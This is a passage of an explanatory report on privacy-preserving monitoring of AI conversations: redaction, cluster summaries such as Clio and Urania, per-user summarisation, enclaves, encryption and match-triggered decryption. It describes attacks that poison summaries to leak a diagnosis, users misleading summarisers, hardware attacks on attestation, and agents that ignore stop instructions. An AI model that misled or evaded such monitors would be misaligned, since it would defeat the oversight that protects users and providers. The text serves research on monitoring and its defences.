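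A provider can reduce this problem without retraining the model, because the filter only marks spans and other software controls how they are displayed. For a suspected cyberattack, that software could hide names and phone numbers but show server addresses. It could also number the placeholders (PERSON 1, PERSON 2) so that a reviewer can tell whether two sentences refer to the same person.

### Redaction in Project Lily

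Reports about Project Lily in September 2026 gave a rare view of redaction in real conversations. In this project, OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to help improve ChatGPT's replies by reading conversations, summarising what each user wanted and rating several possible replies from one to seven. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* notes that this work is separate from manual safety checks, so the reports are not evidence of what OpenAI's safety reviewers see.

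OpenAI runs conversations through Privacy Filter before contractors see them, and the contractors do not see usernames. Cox reported that the company acknowledged the filter can miss "uncommon identifying information or content with personal significance in context," particularly in shorter conversations. This fits the test results, since a short conversation gives less context for what a name or number refers to. The reports do not establish how often the filter misses such details.

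Project Lily also shows contractors context that makes redaction less effective. Above the prompt, they can see a summary of the user's "memories," which may describe earlier uses of ChatGPT and roughly where the person lives. A redacted message about a fall in a bell tower is easier to trace when the writer's region and profession appear above it. Providers should leave such account background out of a flagged message unless the reviewer asks for it.

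Users may still need to be told that people read their conversations, even when the text is redacted. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) cites a September 2025 ruling by the European Union's highest court that a company's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, whether or not the eventual recipient could identify them.

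### Clio's summaries of many conversations

A provider can avoid showing individual conversations at all by describing what many of them have in common. Anthropic built Clio to do this, and Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it works:

1. **Describe each conversation.** A small Claude model writes a short description, such as what the user asked for, with instructions to leave out private information.
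2. **Group similar descriptions.** Software turns the descriptions into embeddings and sorts them into clusters around a chosen number of central points.
3. **Discard small clusters.** Each cluster must contain a minimum number of conversations and of separate accounts.
4. **Summarise each cluster.** A larger Claude model reads a sample of the descriptions and writes a title and a short summary, again without private information.
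5. **Audit the summaries.** Another model rates each summary for privacy, and software removes those that fail.
6. **Arrange the clusters.** Clio sorts them into broader categories, which analysts browse as a map or a tree.

In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In their test on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful topics, its accuracy was 84%. Clio was less reliable on long conversations about several subjects, because its descriptions sometimes left out some of the user's requests.

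In a privacy test, a model rated the text at each stage from 1 (an individual is easily identifiable) to 5 (nobody is). A score of 3, which might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people, counted as acceptable. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the originals scored 1 or 2, and the share fell to about 1.5% after the first stage. Nearly all the cluster summaries scored 5, and none scored below 4.

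The rating model correctly rated 98% of 1,237 test examples, but many of the violations were names, addresses and financial details that Tamkin and colleagues had inserted. Catching those is weaker evidence that the model notices identifying combinations, such as a bell-ringer with a clotting disorder.

Clio is good at finding misuse that no single conversation reveals. It found one large cluster in which many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and removed them. Clio also helped find that Anthropic's safety classifiers were wrongly flagging requests for help with CVs and with the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. A provider can discover errors like these without anyone reading the harmless conversations.

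According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, employees who use Clio to study general patterns cannot see raw conversations. For safety investigations, however, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster size and the audit, and a small group of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. Anthropic has good reason to do this, since the minimum size would discard a lone hospital employee attacking an insurer. But the reassuring privacy results then do not apply to the runs that matter most for monitoring.

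### An attack on Clio's summaries

Clio has since been renamed Anthropic Insights. Three outside institutions used it for their own studies in spring 2026, as Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes. Anthropic also released the summaries publicly.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed that summaries like these can leak a particular person's diagnosis. They built a local copy of Clio and gave it 1,000 real conversations from WildChat along with synthetic medical ones. They assumed an attacker who knows a patient's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker adds conversations designed to join the patient's cluster and influence its summary, then looks for the diagnosis in the published result.

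In its most cautious form, the attack names a disease only when the summary appears to reveal one. When the copy of Clio ran on Qwen models, the attack named a disease for 65% of the patients and was right 98% of the time. With Claude models, for which Anthropic designed Clio's instructions, it named one for 17% and was always right. A language model given the same facts but no summaries guessed correctly for 22% of all patients.

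The leak began at the first stage, where the small Claude model's descriptions included the disease for 49% of the medical conversations and the patient's gender for 53%, despite the instruction to leave out identifying information. Across the four model families that Annamalai and colleagues tested, the audit then caught none of the 163 summaries from which the attack had extracted a disease, and it gave more than half of them the top privacy rating. The auditing model's output gave as reasons that the summaries contained no names or locations and that the symptoms were common. The redacted discharge letter has the same weakness, since several ordinary facts in it together identify one person.

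A larger pool of conversations offers some protection. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of patients exposed fell from 26% in a pool of 1,000 conversations to 8% in 10,000 and 2% in 100,000. Clio's real runs often cover a million or more conversations. The experiment used synthetic patients and did not involve Anthropic's live system, so it does not show that any real user's diagnosis has leaked.

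Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. It also commissioned an outside audit of the 2026 studies, and the auditors' testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider outsiders who add conversations to influence the summaries. The objection is fair because publishing the summaries gives such people a motive and lets them see the result.

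The main lesson for masked monitoring is that users write part of the input to any summary, so they can influence what it reveals. A fixed set of labels gives them much less influence. Annamalai and colleagues think open-ended extraction would be unlikely against OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT use, which assigns predefined labels and publishes only totals covering at least 100 users. They warn that a rare combination of labels could still identify someone.

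### Urania and the cost of a guarantee

Google's Urania produces summaries like Clio's but adds differential privacy, the mathematical limit on how much one record can change the output. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, achieve this by keeping the conversations away from the model that writes the final summaries:

1. Software turns a description of each conversation into an embedding, and a differentially private method chooses the centres of the clusters.
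2. Software adds noise to each cluster's size and drops the clusters that appear too small.
3. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords each from a fixed list of about 200.
4. Software adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common keywords.
5. A language model writes the summary from those keywords alone.

A patient's name can appear in a summary through the keywords only if it is on the list, and the list contains only words that many conversations share. Even if the model in the last step misbehaves, it has no private information to reveal.

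Each step that adds noise uses part of the privacy budget ε. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics in non-private summaries survived at different settings. The totals below include the budget for building the keyword list.

| Total ε | Topics kept |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

Both ends of this range have drawbacks. An ε of 17 would allow one conversation to make an outcome 24 million times as likely, which is a very weak privacy guarantee. At an ε of 5 the factor is about 150, but the number of clusters falls from roughly 3,700 to 300 and most topics disappear. Lowering ε from 17 to 14 cut the number of summaries by only 11% but the number of topics by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the clustering method leaves out certain kinds of conversation, though they could not tell which. Rare misuse is an obvious candidate.

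The remaining summaries are also vaguer. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the ordinary system categorised the conversation as Russian language support, while Urania categorised it as "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology." A language model judge still rated Urania's summaries better in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but Liu and colleagues caution that human judges might notice the loss of detail more.

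Urania's guarantee does make attacks harder. Annamalai and colleagues tested their attack with Claude models. The diagnoses it extracted were correct 48% of the time against Urania with ε at 25 and 65% with ε at 50, compared with 100% against the copy of Clio. The researchers chose these weak privacy settings for comparison and do not recommend them. Urania protects single conversations rather than people, so someone who discusses an illness in 20 conversations gets much less protection than the stated ε suggests.

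In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), Google applies Urania to the text prompts that people write when they generate and edit images. Researchers are also trying to improve on Urania, and *SHIP* (2026) compares against it and four other differentially private methods. These systems can show a provider what its users are doing in general, but by design they cannot reveal an individual dangerous session.

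### Summarising one user's history

To detect individual misuse, Anthropic developed hierarchical summarisation, which it used to monitor Claude's computer use after launching the feature in October 2024. A request to click a button might come from someone testing a website or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that processes one request at a time cannot distinguish the two. The system therefore works in two stages, as Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (2025).

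A language model first condenses each prompt and reply, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a summary of a few hundred tokens that records what the user wanted and what resulted. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from a single user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report gives a level of harm and cites the interactions that best support its conclusions. If the reviewer agrees that the report suggests a violation, they open the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

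Summarising can also find kinds of misuse that nobody listed in advance. Sumers and colleagues report that the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions did not specifically mention. When staff compared first-stage summaries with the originals, they judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to assess harm and 98% complete enough. Reports on overall patterns are harder to score, and Sumers and colleagues used reviewers' experience as evidence that these reports were reliable.

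In the hospital session, the second stage could connect the search for a weak point (message 17) with the attempted break-in (message 31). If the reviewer then opened both messages and five others chosen at random, they would see five harmless messages instead of 38. The random sample reduces privacy somewhat, but without it the reviewer would see only the evidence that the model had selected. Redacting those five messages would limit the loss of privacy and still give the reviewer a general idea of how the employee normally uses the model, which is all they need from the sample.

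Summarising a conversation does not anonymise it, and Anthropic sensibly gives the summaries the same access controls as the original text. A user who is misusing the model also has a reason to write text that misleads the summariser, which is partly why Anthropic keeps the summariser's exact instructions secret.

### Choosing what the reviewer sees

| Method | What it hides | What a reviewer can decide | Main weakness |
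|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Names, numbers and other listed details | Whether one message is dangerous | Leaves identifying context and may remove evidence |
| Clio with all its protections | Individual conversations | Whether a widespread pattern needs investigating | Drops rare cases, and crafted conversations can make it leak |
| Urania | Individual conversations, with a mathematical limit | How people use the model in general | Loses most detail when the limit is strict |
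| Hierarchical summarisation | Most of a long history, until the reviewer opens it | Whether one user's behaviour adds up to misuse | Summaries can contain private details or mislead |

When a message is flagged, the provider should first show the reviewer a redacted copy of it. The provider should redact the message only after the monitor has scored the original, because the passwords and server addresses that the filter removes can be strong evidence of an attack. If the reviewer needs more context, a report on the user's history can show which other messages to open. The provider should use Clio-style grouping across many cases, rather than within one, to find harmless subjects that the monitor keeps flagging by mistake.

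Reviewers will sometimes need a detail that the software has hidden. Staged disclosure can also work within a message, if the system lets them uncover one placeholder at a time instead of switching to the full original. To decide whether message 31 is an attack on the insurer, a reviewer might uncover the server's address and leave every patient's name redacted. The provider then has to measure how often reviewers who work this way reach the right decision.

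## Keeping unflagged content unreadable with encryption and secure hardware

Redaction and summaries limit what reviewers see, but the provider still has the original text, which an intruder could steal or a court could demand. Other designs are meant to make unflagged text unreadable to the provider itself. A provider can run the monitor inside secure hardware, have it compute on encrypted text, or encrypt the text so that only a suspicious match unlocks it. Each design has to cover the model that answers as well as the monitor.

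### Attestation and the release of keys

A secure enclave is an isolated hardware environment designed to hide its contents from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so an administrator who copies that memory gets scrambled data. Software inside the enclave works on readable text, so a full-sized language model can run there.

Before a user's device sends anything, it needs evidence that it has reached a genuine enclave running approved software. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware, provides that evidence. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes the exchange for a service that summarises messages and suggests wording:

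1. The device sends a random number when it asks to connect, so that nobody can reply with an old attestation.
2. Software in the enclave creates a public key and a matching private key. The private key stays inside.
3. The processor signs a report containing a fingerprint of the software that started in the enclave. The report also ties that software to the public key and the random number.
4. The device checks the signature against a root key from the chip maker AMD, which Meta builds into WhatsApp. It also checks for proof that an outside company, Cloudflare, has logged the software's fingerprint.
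5. If every check passes, the device encrypts the messages with keys that only it and the enclave hold.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a similar system, announced in 2024, for AI features on iPhones, iPads and Macs. The device encrypts each request's key only for servers whose attested software matches a public log, so a server running altered software cannot open the request. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) leaves more of the checking to Google. Google's internal systems check each server and issue it a secret key, and a user's device connects only to servers that prove they have it. Google published fingerprints of the software and brought in an outside auditor, but as of November 2025 it had not yet let independent experts inspect the attestation evidence.

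Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is harmless. A monitor that reported every mention of a trade union would pass attestation as long as the log listed its software. Someone therefore has to inspect the code. Apple promises to publish every production build within 90 days of logging it. Meta makes its programs available to eligible researchers but keeps its models and system prompts private, and in a monitor the model largely determines what gets flagged.

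A provider can work around this by having the published code limit the output. If that code can send only one of 25 results per session, as in the earlier example of categories and severities, even a secret or badly trained model can leak at most 4.6 bits.

### What leaves the enclave

An enclave doesn't keep messages private if its software copies them into an error log. Apple left out remote access and general-purpose logging, so only predefined, audited logs and measurements can leave a server. Google's system exports nothing by default. WhatsApp's system exports ordinary text logs only when they match an approved pattern, and the filter is part of the attested software.

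Meta also hides the results of any classifiers that run inside the secure hardware. It conceals the amount of traffic between components too, because an observer might guess a classifier's verdict from it. This protects attackers as well as everyone else, so masked monitoring would also have to send an alert when a classifier flags something.

An exception to a strict output rule can let out a lot of information. When a question to WhatsApp's assistant needs current information, a model in the enclave writes a web search query and sends it out in readable form. Meta allows up to five queries per prompt, each up to 100 characters long, which together can carry more than 800 times as much information as the alert. Users can see the queries and turn the feature off, but nobody would give a suspected attacker the same control over alerts.

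The three companies also try to hide who sends each request. An outside company relays the connection, which hides the user's network address, and an anonymous token proves that the user is entitled to the service. This makes it hard to direct a chosen person's requests to a compromised server. Apple also says that each device encrypts a request for only a few servers, so one compromised server could decrypt only a small share of requests.

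That anonymity prevents the provider from blocking an account whose messages the monitor flags. One compromise would be to encrypt the account number along with the message and have the enclave release the number only with an alert. The provider would then learn which account sent messages 17 and 31, the two about the insurer's network, but nothing about accounts without alerts.

The enclaves also delete each request once they have answered it. The WhatsApp app resends the earlier conversation with every request, so a monitor could connect message 17 with message 31 in the same session, but not with a request from last week. Resending also adds computation, because Meta discards the model's intermediate results after each request and the model has to process the earlier messages again. Over a session of 40 messages, it would process 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 messages instead of 40. The rest of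 the computation is ordinary, and Google runs its private service on the same infrastructure it uses to serve its models at millions of queries a second.

Deleting the text makes mistakes harder to correct. If the employee disputes an alert, the provider has no copy of the session to check, so the employee would have to supply one. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk about work at OpenAI, Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges of these designs. OpenAI's Private Inference, which the next section covers, has the same problems.

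### Attacks on the hardware

Users of an enclave have to trust the chip maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways around the chips' protections. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* covers an attack disclosed in April 2026 on AMD's SEV-SNP, the enclave technology that both WhatsApp's and Google's systems use. Someone who controls a server's firmware can interfere with how the chip sets up its protections, then read and change an enclave's memory and forge its attestation, without physical access to the machine. In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) reported another software-only attack with the same results.

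AMD listed firmware updates for Fabricked, and attestation lets clients enforce such updates. The signed report includes the firmware version, and WhatsApp refuses to connect to an enclave whose firmware is below a minimum version.

Flaws in the hardware itself are harder to repair. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a small circuit board, built from $159 of parts, that sits between a server's processor and its memory and makes the memory discard some of what the processor writes. The processor can detect that the remaining data is encrypted, but not that it is out of date. On Intel's TDX, another enclave technology, the researchers used the board to read a protected machine's memory and to make a machine with a backdoor pass attestation as a trusted one. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports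 that reading another machine's memory worked only in TDX's default mode, while forging attestation also worked in the stricter mode.

The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access to install the board. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the attack had a more limited effect on AMD's chips, and both Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside the scope of their products' protections. *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) reports that AMD said the same about an earlier attack, TEE.fail, and planned no fix.

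Excluding physical access is reasonable when a hospital rents a server from a cloud company whose buildings it trusts. But it seriously weakens a provider's promise that it cannot read its users' text, because the provider's technicians, or those of its cloud company, can open the servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues also point out that a government could compel access.

Apple has done the most to narrow that gap. It takes detailed images of each server's components before sealing it, fits a switch that detects tampering, and has an outside observer monitor the checks when the server reaches the data centre. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes extending the service to Google's data centres, using Intel's TDX and Nvidia chips. Hardware from at least two independent companies must support the attestation of any component that could leak user data if compromised, so forging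 Intel's report alone should not be enough to fool a device.

An attacker might also redirect a connection to a different machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar found that attestation of this kind shows what software is running but not where. A device can check a legitimate server and then encrypt its data for a malicious one. The article names WhatsApp's system among those affected. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that redirection is a threat only if someone can physically attack the destination machine, and proposes certifying which organisation each machine belongs to. Meta's October 2026 version logs the identities of its authorised machines, which should make it harder to redirect a connection to an outsider's machine.

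Software audits have found different problems. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. One was that attestations had no guarantee of freshness, which the random number in step 1 now provides. NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days on Google's system but did not examine the underlying AMD platform, so its report provides little information about attacks such as Fabricked. According to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025), the auditors found that timing in the relay could reveal users' identities under certain conditions. Google rated the risk low because traffic from many users obscures the pattern.

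France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, concludes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that confidential computing has vulnerabilities and lacks security certification but still adds significant protection. For masked monitoring, an enclave is a good defence against curious employees and stolen passwords but a much weaker one against a provider or government prepared to tamper with the servers.

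### Computing on encrypted text

Homomorphic encryption removes the need to trust the chip. The user encrypts the text, the provider computes on the encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and the result is an encrypted answer that only the holder of the user's key can read. If Enc encrypts, Dec decrypts and Eval carries out a function *f* on encrypted data, then

Dec(Eval(*f*, Enc(*x*))) ≈ *f*(*x*).

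CKKS, the scheme that language-model researchers commonly use, gives approximate answers and packs thousands of numbers into each encrypted block. It offers addition, multiplication and a "rotation" that shifts numbers to different positions in the block. Software has to build or approximate everything else a language model does from these operations. Each multiplication uses up part of a fixed allowance. When it runs out, the software has to refresh the block, which is slow; otherwise, nobody can decrypt it.

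Multi-party computation instead splits each number between parties who do not share what they hold. Suppose all arithmetic is modulo 11, so only the remainder after dividing by 11 is kept. To hide the number 4, the user keeps 9 and gives the provider 6, since 9 + 6 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 4. The provider cannot tell from the 6 alone which number was hidden. To add two hidden numbers, each party adds the pieces it holds.

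Multiplication takes more work. To multiply hidden numbers *x* and *y*, the parties use random numbers *a* and *b* and their product *c*, which they prepared in advance and also hold only in pieces. They reveal α = *x* − *a* and β = *y* − *b*, which look random, and combine their pieces using

*xy* = *c* + α*b* + β*a* + αβ.

For example, if *x* is 4, *y* is 2, *a* is 3 and *b* is 5, then modulo 11, *c* is 4, α is 1 and β is 8. The sum is 4 + 5 + 24 + 8 = 41, which is 8 modulo 11, the correct value of *xy*. The parties have to exchange α and β for every such multiplication, so running a large model this way takes a great deal of communication.

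Researchers usually test these methods on BERT-base, a small language model from 2018 that suits tasks such as sorting documents. *EncFormer* (2026) reports that BERT-base takes about 4.5 milliseconds to run without encryption on one Nvidia A100 processor. *MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives times for three systems that run BERT-base on encrypted text of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. *FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines homomorphic encryption with multi-party computation to run a different kind of model on longer texts.

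| System | Text length | Time per text |
|---|---|---|
| THOR | 128 tokens | 10 minutes |
| Powerformer, which simplifies the model | 128 tokens | 5.7 minutes |
| MOAI | 128 tokens | 2.4 minutes |
| FESC | 2,048 tokens | 77 minutes |

MOAI saves time mainly by avoiding rotations, which are among the slowest operations. It uses 9,648 rotations for the model's matrix multiplications, less than half as many as THOR. When Zhang and colleagues ran both systems in the same environment, MOAI took 53% less time, so part of the difference in the table comes from the test conditions.

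The 2.4 minutes is also an average over a batch. A typical encrypted block can hold 256 texts of this length. If the batch was that size, all the results would arrive together after about ten hours, far too late to pause a reply.

Even so, MOAI is about 31,000 times slower than running the model without encryption. For the service with 10 million sessions a day, checking 128 tokens from each session would need about 16,000 processors running around the clock. Without encryption, one processor could do the same work in half a day.

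Longer texts make the problem worse. BERT compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples that part of the work. Zhu and colleagues use a model whose work grows only in proportion to length, but it still took 77 minutes for 2,048 tokens, which is too slow for a live service. Four processors reduced the time to 36 minutes. Several discharge letters together could easily exceed 2,048 tokens.

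A linear probe's weighted sum would take little compute under encryption, but the probe's inputs are the activations of the answering model, so that much larger model would have to run under encryption too.

Besides speed, another obstacle is who receives the result. In both MOAI and FESC, the user receives the answer and the provider learns nothing, which is right for a private assistant but useless for a monitor. If only the hospital employee could decrypt the verdict on message 17, the employee would have no reason to report it. The provider could hold the key instead, but it could then decrypt every message. The hospital and the provider could each hold half of the key and agree to decrypt only verdicts, but together they could still decrypt anything. Multi-party computation could give the verdict directly to the provider, but the designers would have to build the protocol for that purpose.

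Such a protocol would also have to handle dishonest users. The security proof by Zhu and colleagues assumes that both parties follow the rules, even if they try to learn more than they should. An attacker could send one text to the model and a harmless one to the monitor, so the system would need proof that the two texts are the same.

### BlindBox and unlocking on a match

Conditional decryption avoids much of this cost by doing very little with the encrypted text. In *BlindBox* (2015), Justine Sherry, Chang Lan, Raluca Ada Popa and Sylvia Ratnasamy applied it to the network devices that companies use to search traffic for signs of attack. Ordinary encryption prevents those devices from reading the traffic, and BlindBox restores part of their function:

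1. The sender's software cuts the traffic into short pieces, encrypts each one, and sends them alongside the normal encrypted connection.
2. The inspection device obtains encrypted versions of its suspicious keywords. The protocol hides the keywords from the sender and the sender's key from the device.
3. The device compares the encrypted pieces with the encrypted keywords, and learns only where they match.
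4. In a version called "probable cause privacy", a match also gives the device the key to the whole connection, which it can then decrypt and inspect fully.

Step 4 hides the connection's key by combining it with the encrypted form of each piece of text. Suppose the key is 6, and the encryption turns the word "exploit" into the number 9. The sender adds them to get 15, which is 4 modulo 11, and transmits the 4. A device with "exploit" on its list can also compute the 9 and subtract it from 4, which gives −5, or 6 modulo 11, and so recovers the key. A device without that word cannot work out what to subtract, and real keys are far too long to guess.

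BlindBox inspects traffic quickly once a connection is running, but preparing about 3,000 rules took around a minute and a half per connection, so it suits connections that stay open for a long time. It also relies on a trusted organisation to write the rules, and on at least one end of the connection being honest.

Its main weakness for masked monitoring is that one match exposes every message, unless the system uses a separate key for each. A match on message 17 would also expose the other 38 messages, which are harmless. A network engineer could also trigger a match, because they would use many of the same keywords as an attacker.

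### Apple's 2021 design and secret sharing

In August 2021, Apple announced a design for detecting images of child sexual abuse among photos that people uploaded to its iCloud storage service. The design required many matches before anyone could see anything. The phone would compute a hash of each photo, a short code meant to stay the same if someone resized or compressed the image, and then upload the photo with an encrypted "safety voucher".

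The phone held a scrambled list of hashes of known abuse images, so it could not determine whether a photo matched. Apple's server could remove the outer layer of encryption only from the vouchers of matching photos. Each of these vouchers contained one share of an account-specific key and a low-resolution copy of the photo encrypted with that key. The server could rebuild the key only after collecting enough shares, initially about 30. A person would then review the matching photos before Apple made a report. Phones would also send dummy vouchers so that Apple could not count the real matches below the threshold.

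The shares come from a method called secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the secret key is 7 and two shares should be enough to recover it. The phone picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

*y* = 7 + 3*x* (modulo 11).

The secret is the value of *y* where *x* is 0, and each share is another point on the line. At *x* = 1, *y* is 10, so the first share is (1, 10). At *x* = 2, *y* is 13, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 11, so the second share is (2, 2).

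Someone with only (1, 10) knows that the secret plus the slope equals 10 modulo 11. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 10, or 5 with a slope of 5. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the phone chose the slope at random, so the share reveals nothing about the secret.

The two shares give a slope of (2 − 10) / (2 − 1) = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Subtracting 3 from 10 gives the secret, 7. To require five shares, the phone would use a curve with four random coefficients, *y* = 7 + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴. Four points on this curve would leave every secret equally likely.

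The mathematics protects photos that do not match, but it does not guarantee that the list contains only abuse images. Apple planned to include only hashes supplied by at least two child-safety organisations in different countries. Within weeks of the announcement, researchers had extracted a version of the hash function from Apple's software and produced pairs of different images with the same hash. Apple replied that this was not the final version and that its servers would run a second check. Many critics objected to any scanning on users' own devices (discussed in a later section). Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and confirmed in December 2022 that it had dropped it.

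### What a threshold buys

Suppose a provider applied the same idea to AI requests, using a monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If someone makes 1,000 harmless requests and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance of five or more is only about 0.4%.

The table also shows what the threshold does to real misuse, with 90% recall. The last two columns count only flags on dangerous requests.

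| Flags needed | Harmless accounts opened | Accounts with 2 dangerous requests opened | Accounts with 10 dangerous requests opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 26% | 81% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 8% | 0% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 0% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | About 1 in 9 million | 0% | 35% |

A threshold of five protects nearly all harmless users and still catches persistent attackers. The hospital session would never become readable at that threshold, because it contains only two dangerous messages.

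Assuming that errors are independent also understates the risk to harmless users, because a monitor that misjudges someone's work once will probably do so again. The probe Google chose for detecting cyberattacks, described earlier, wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless short security questions. An engineer who asked 100 such questions would have an 81% chance of reaching five flags, even if the errors were independent. The threshold would then expose the engineer almost as reliably as an attacker. Counting several flags on the same subject as one would help, but it would also delay detecting someone who keeps returning to the same target.

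### Known images and open-ended conversation

Apple's problem was much easier than judging conversations because Apple had a list of known images. A copy of an image on the list should produce the same hash, so the encrypted part of the system only had to test whether two hashes were equal. The phone did the harder step, computing the hash from the readable photo. A reviewer could then look at the image to check the match.

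There is no such list for conversations, because there are endless ways to ask for help breaking into a network. Judging a request takes a language model and often the earlier messages. If that model ran on the user's device, as the hash function did, the provider would have to trust results sent from an attacker's device. Exact matching is still useful for known files that people upload to an AI model, such as abuse images or malware.

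Of these designs, only an enclave can run a capable monitor fast enough for conversation. A provider could add a threshold, so that it could read an account's flagged messages only after enough of them had accumulated. The enclave would encrypt each flagged message with an account-specific key and release it with one share of that key. The provider would collect the shares, so the enclave could delete each request and would not need to keep a count. The provider would have to register each account's key in advance. Otherwise, an attacker could supply a new key each time, and the shares could never be combined.

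## How OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 systems for business customers work

In 2026, OpenAI introduced Private Safety Processing and Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for business customers. These systems are mostly simpler than the designs in the previous section. The customer stores the conversations, the provider's software scans them, and the provider's staff receive an alert that contains no text. Both systems followed a dispute about whether an AI company should keep its customers' data at all.

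### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic replaced zero data retention (ZDR) on its strongest models with 30-day storage, because some attacks can be detected only by looking at many requests together. One operation it described in September had targeted about 50 organisations. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), an AI agent in that operation delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

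The rule also allowed people to read some of the stored text. Anthropic lets a small group of approved reviewers open a conversation if, for example, its software has flagged it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes other conversations after 30 days but may keep flagged ones longer.

Anthropic expected customers to dislike this. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* quotes a company report in which Anthropic warned that the policy could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. In August, OpenAI announced that it would continue to offer zero data retention on its most advanced models.

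Regulated companies generally accepted the security argument but still could not use the models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that they would have had to notify their own customers, rework contracts and satisfy internal rules on storing sensitive material. Many also have legal limits on who may see privileged documents or drug safety reports, so they wanted their own trained staff to review any flags.

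The same article points out that Anthropic argued for keeping data for a "meaningful period of time" without showing why that meant 30 days. This is a fair complaint, because if a customer's traffic is steady, a 30-day rule keeps about four times as much text on file as a seven-day rule.

In September, Anthropic gave eligible customers ZDR on Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until its new system was ready. This removed the immediate obstacle for those customers, but it left Anthropic without the analysis across sessions that it had introduced the rule to allow.

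### Private Safety Processing, step by step

OpenAI's older safety systems for ZDR customers evaluate each interaction separately. Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI began rolling out in phases on 22 September 2026, also looks for patterns across related interactions. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article from a US consultancy, draws on OpenAI's implementation guide to explain what happens to the text. Together with OpenAI's own announcement, it gives the following sequence:

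1. Automated safety systems check each prompt and reply.
2. If a classifier refers an interaction for further review, or a sampling policy selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and reply.
3. The system writes this record to the customer's own Amazon or Microsoft cloud storage, with a 30-day expiry. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy.
4. Software reviews related records together. It looks for signs such as repeated attempts to get past safeguards, or an agent that carries on after its user has told it to stop.
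5. If the software identifies a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate it in its own systems.

A customer can add an encryption key that it controls. OpenAI then cannot decrypt a record with its own key alone, so the review works only while the customer lets the system use its key. The customer must also make sure its storage keeps records for the full 30 days.

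In the hospital session, the classifier would probably refer messages 17 and 31, and OpenAI's staff would see something like "cyberattack, high." The other 38 messages would leave no safety record unless the sampling policy selected them. If it selected 5% (an arbitrary figure), the hospital's storage would receive about two of them.

Sampling matters most when every request in an attack looks harmless by itself, because nothing in any single request would lead the classifier to refer it. If the software needs at least two related records to detect a pattern, a 5% sampling rate would capture enough of them from a ten-request attack only 9% of the time, but from a 100-request attack 96% of the time. Raising the rate would help catch shorter attacks but would also store more harmless text.

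"Zero data retention" can now involve keeping some data. The hospital may hold up to 30 days of encrypted AI conversations, and Convective warns that the hospital's access controls and retention policy have to cover them. To speed up replies, OpenAI may also cache encrypted numbers that the model computed from a prompt, keeping them on the processor's local storage for up to 24 hours. Text can often be recovered from a model's internal numbers, so a hospital should count this cache as short-term retention.

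### Private Retention and Safety Retention

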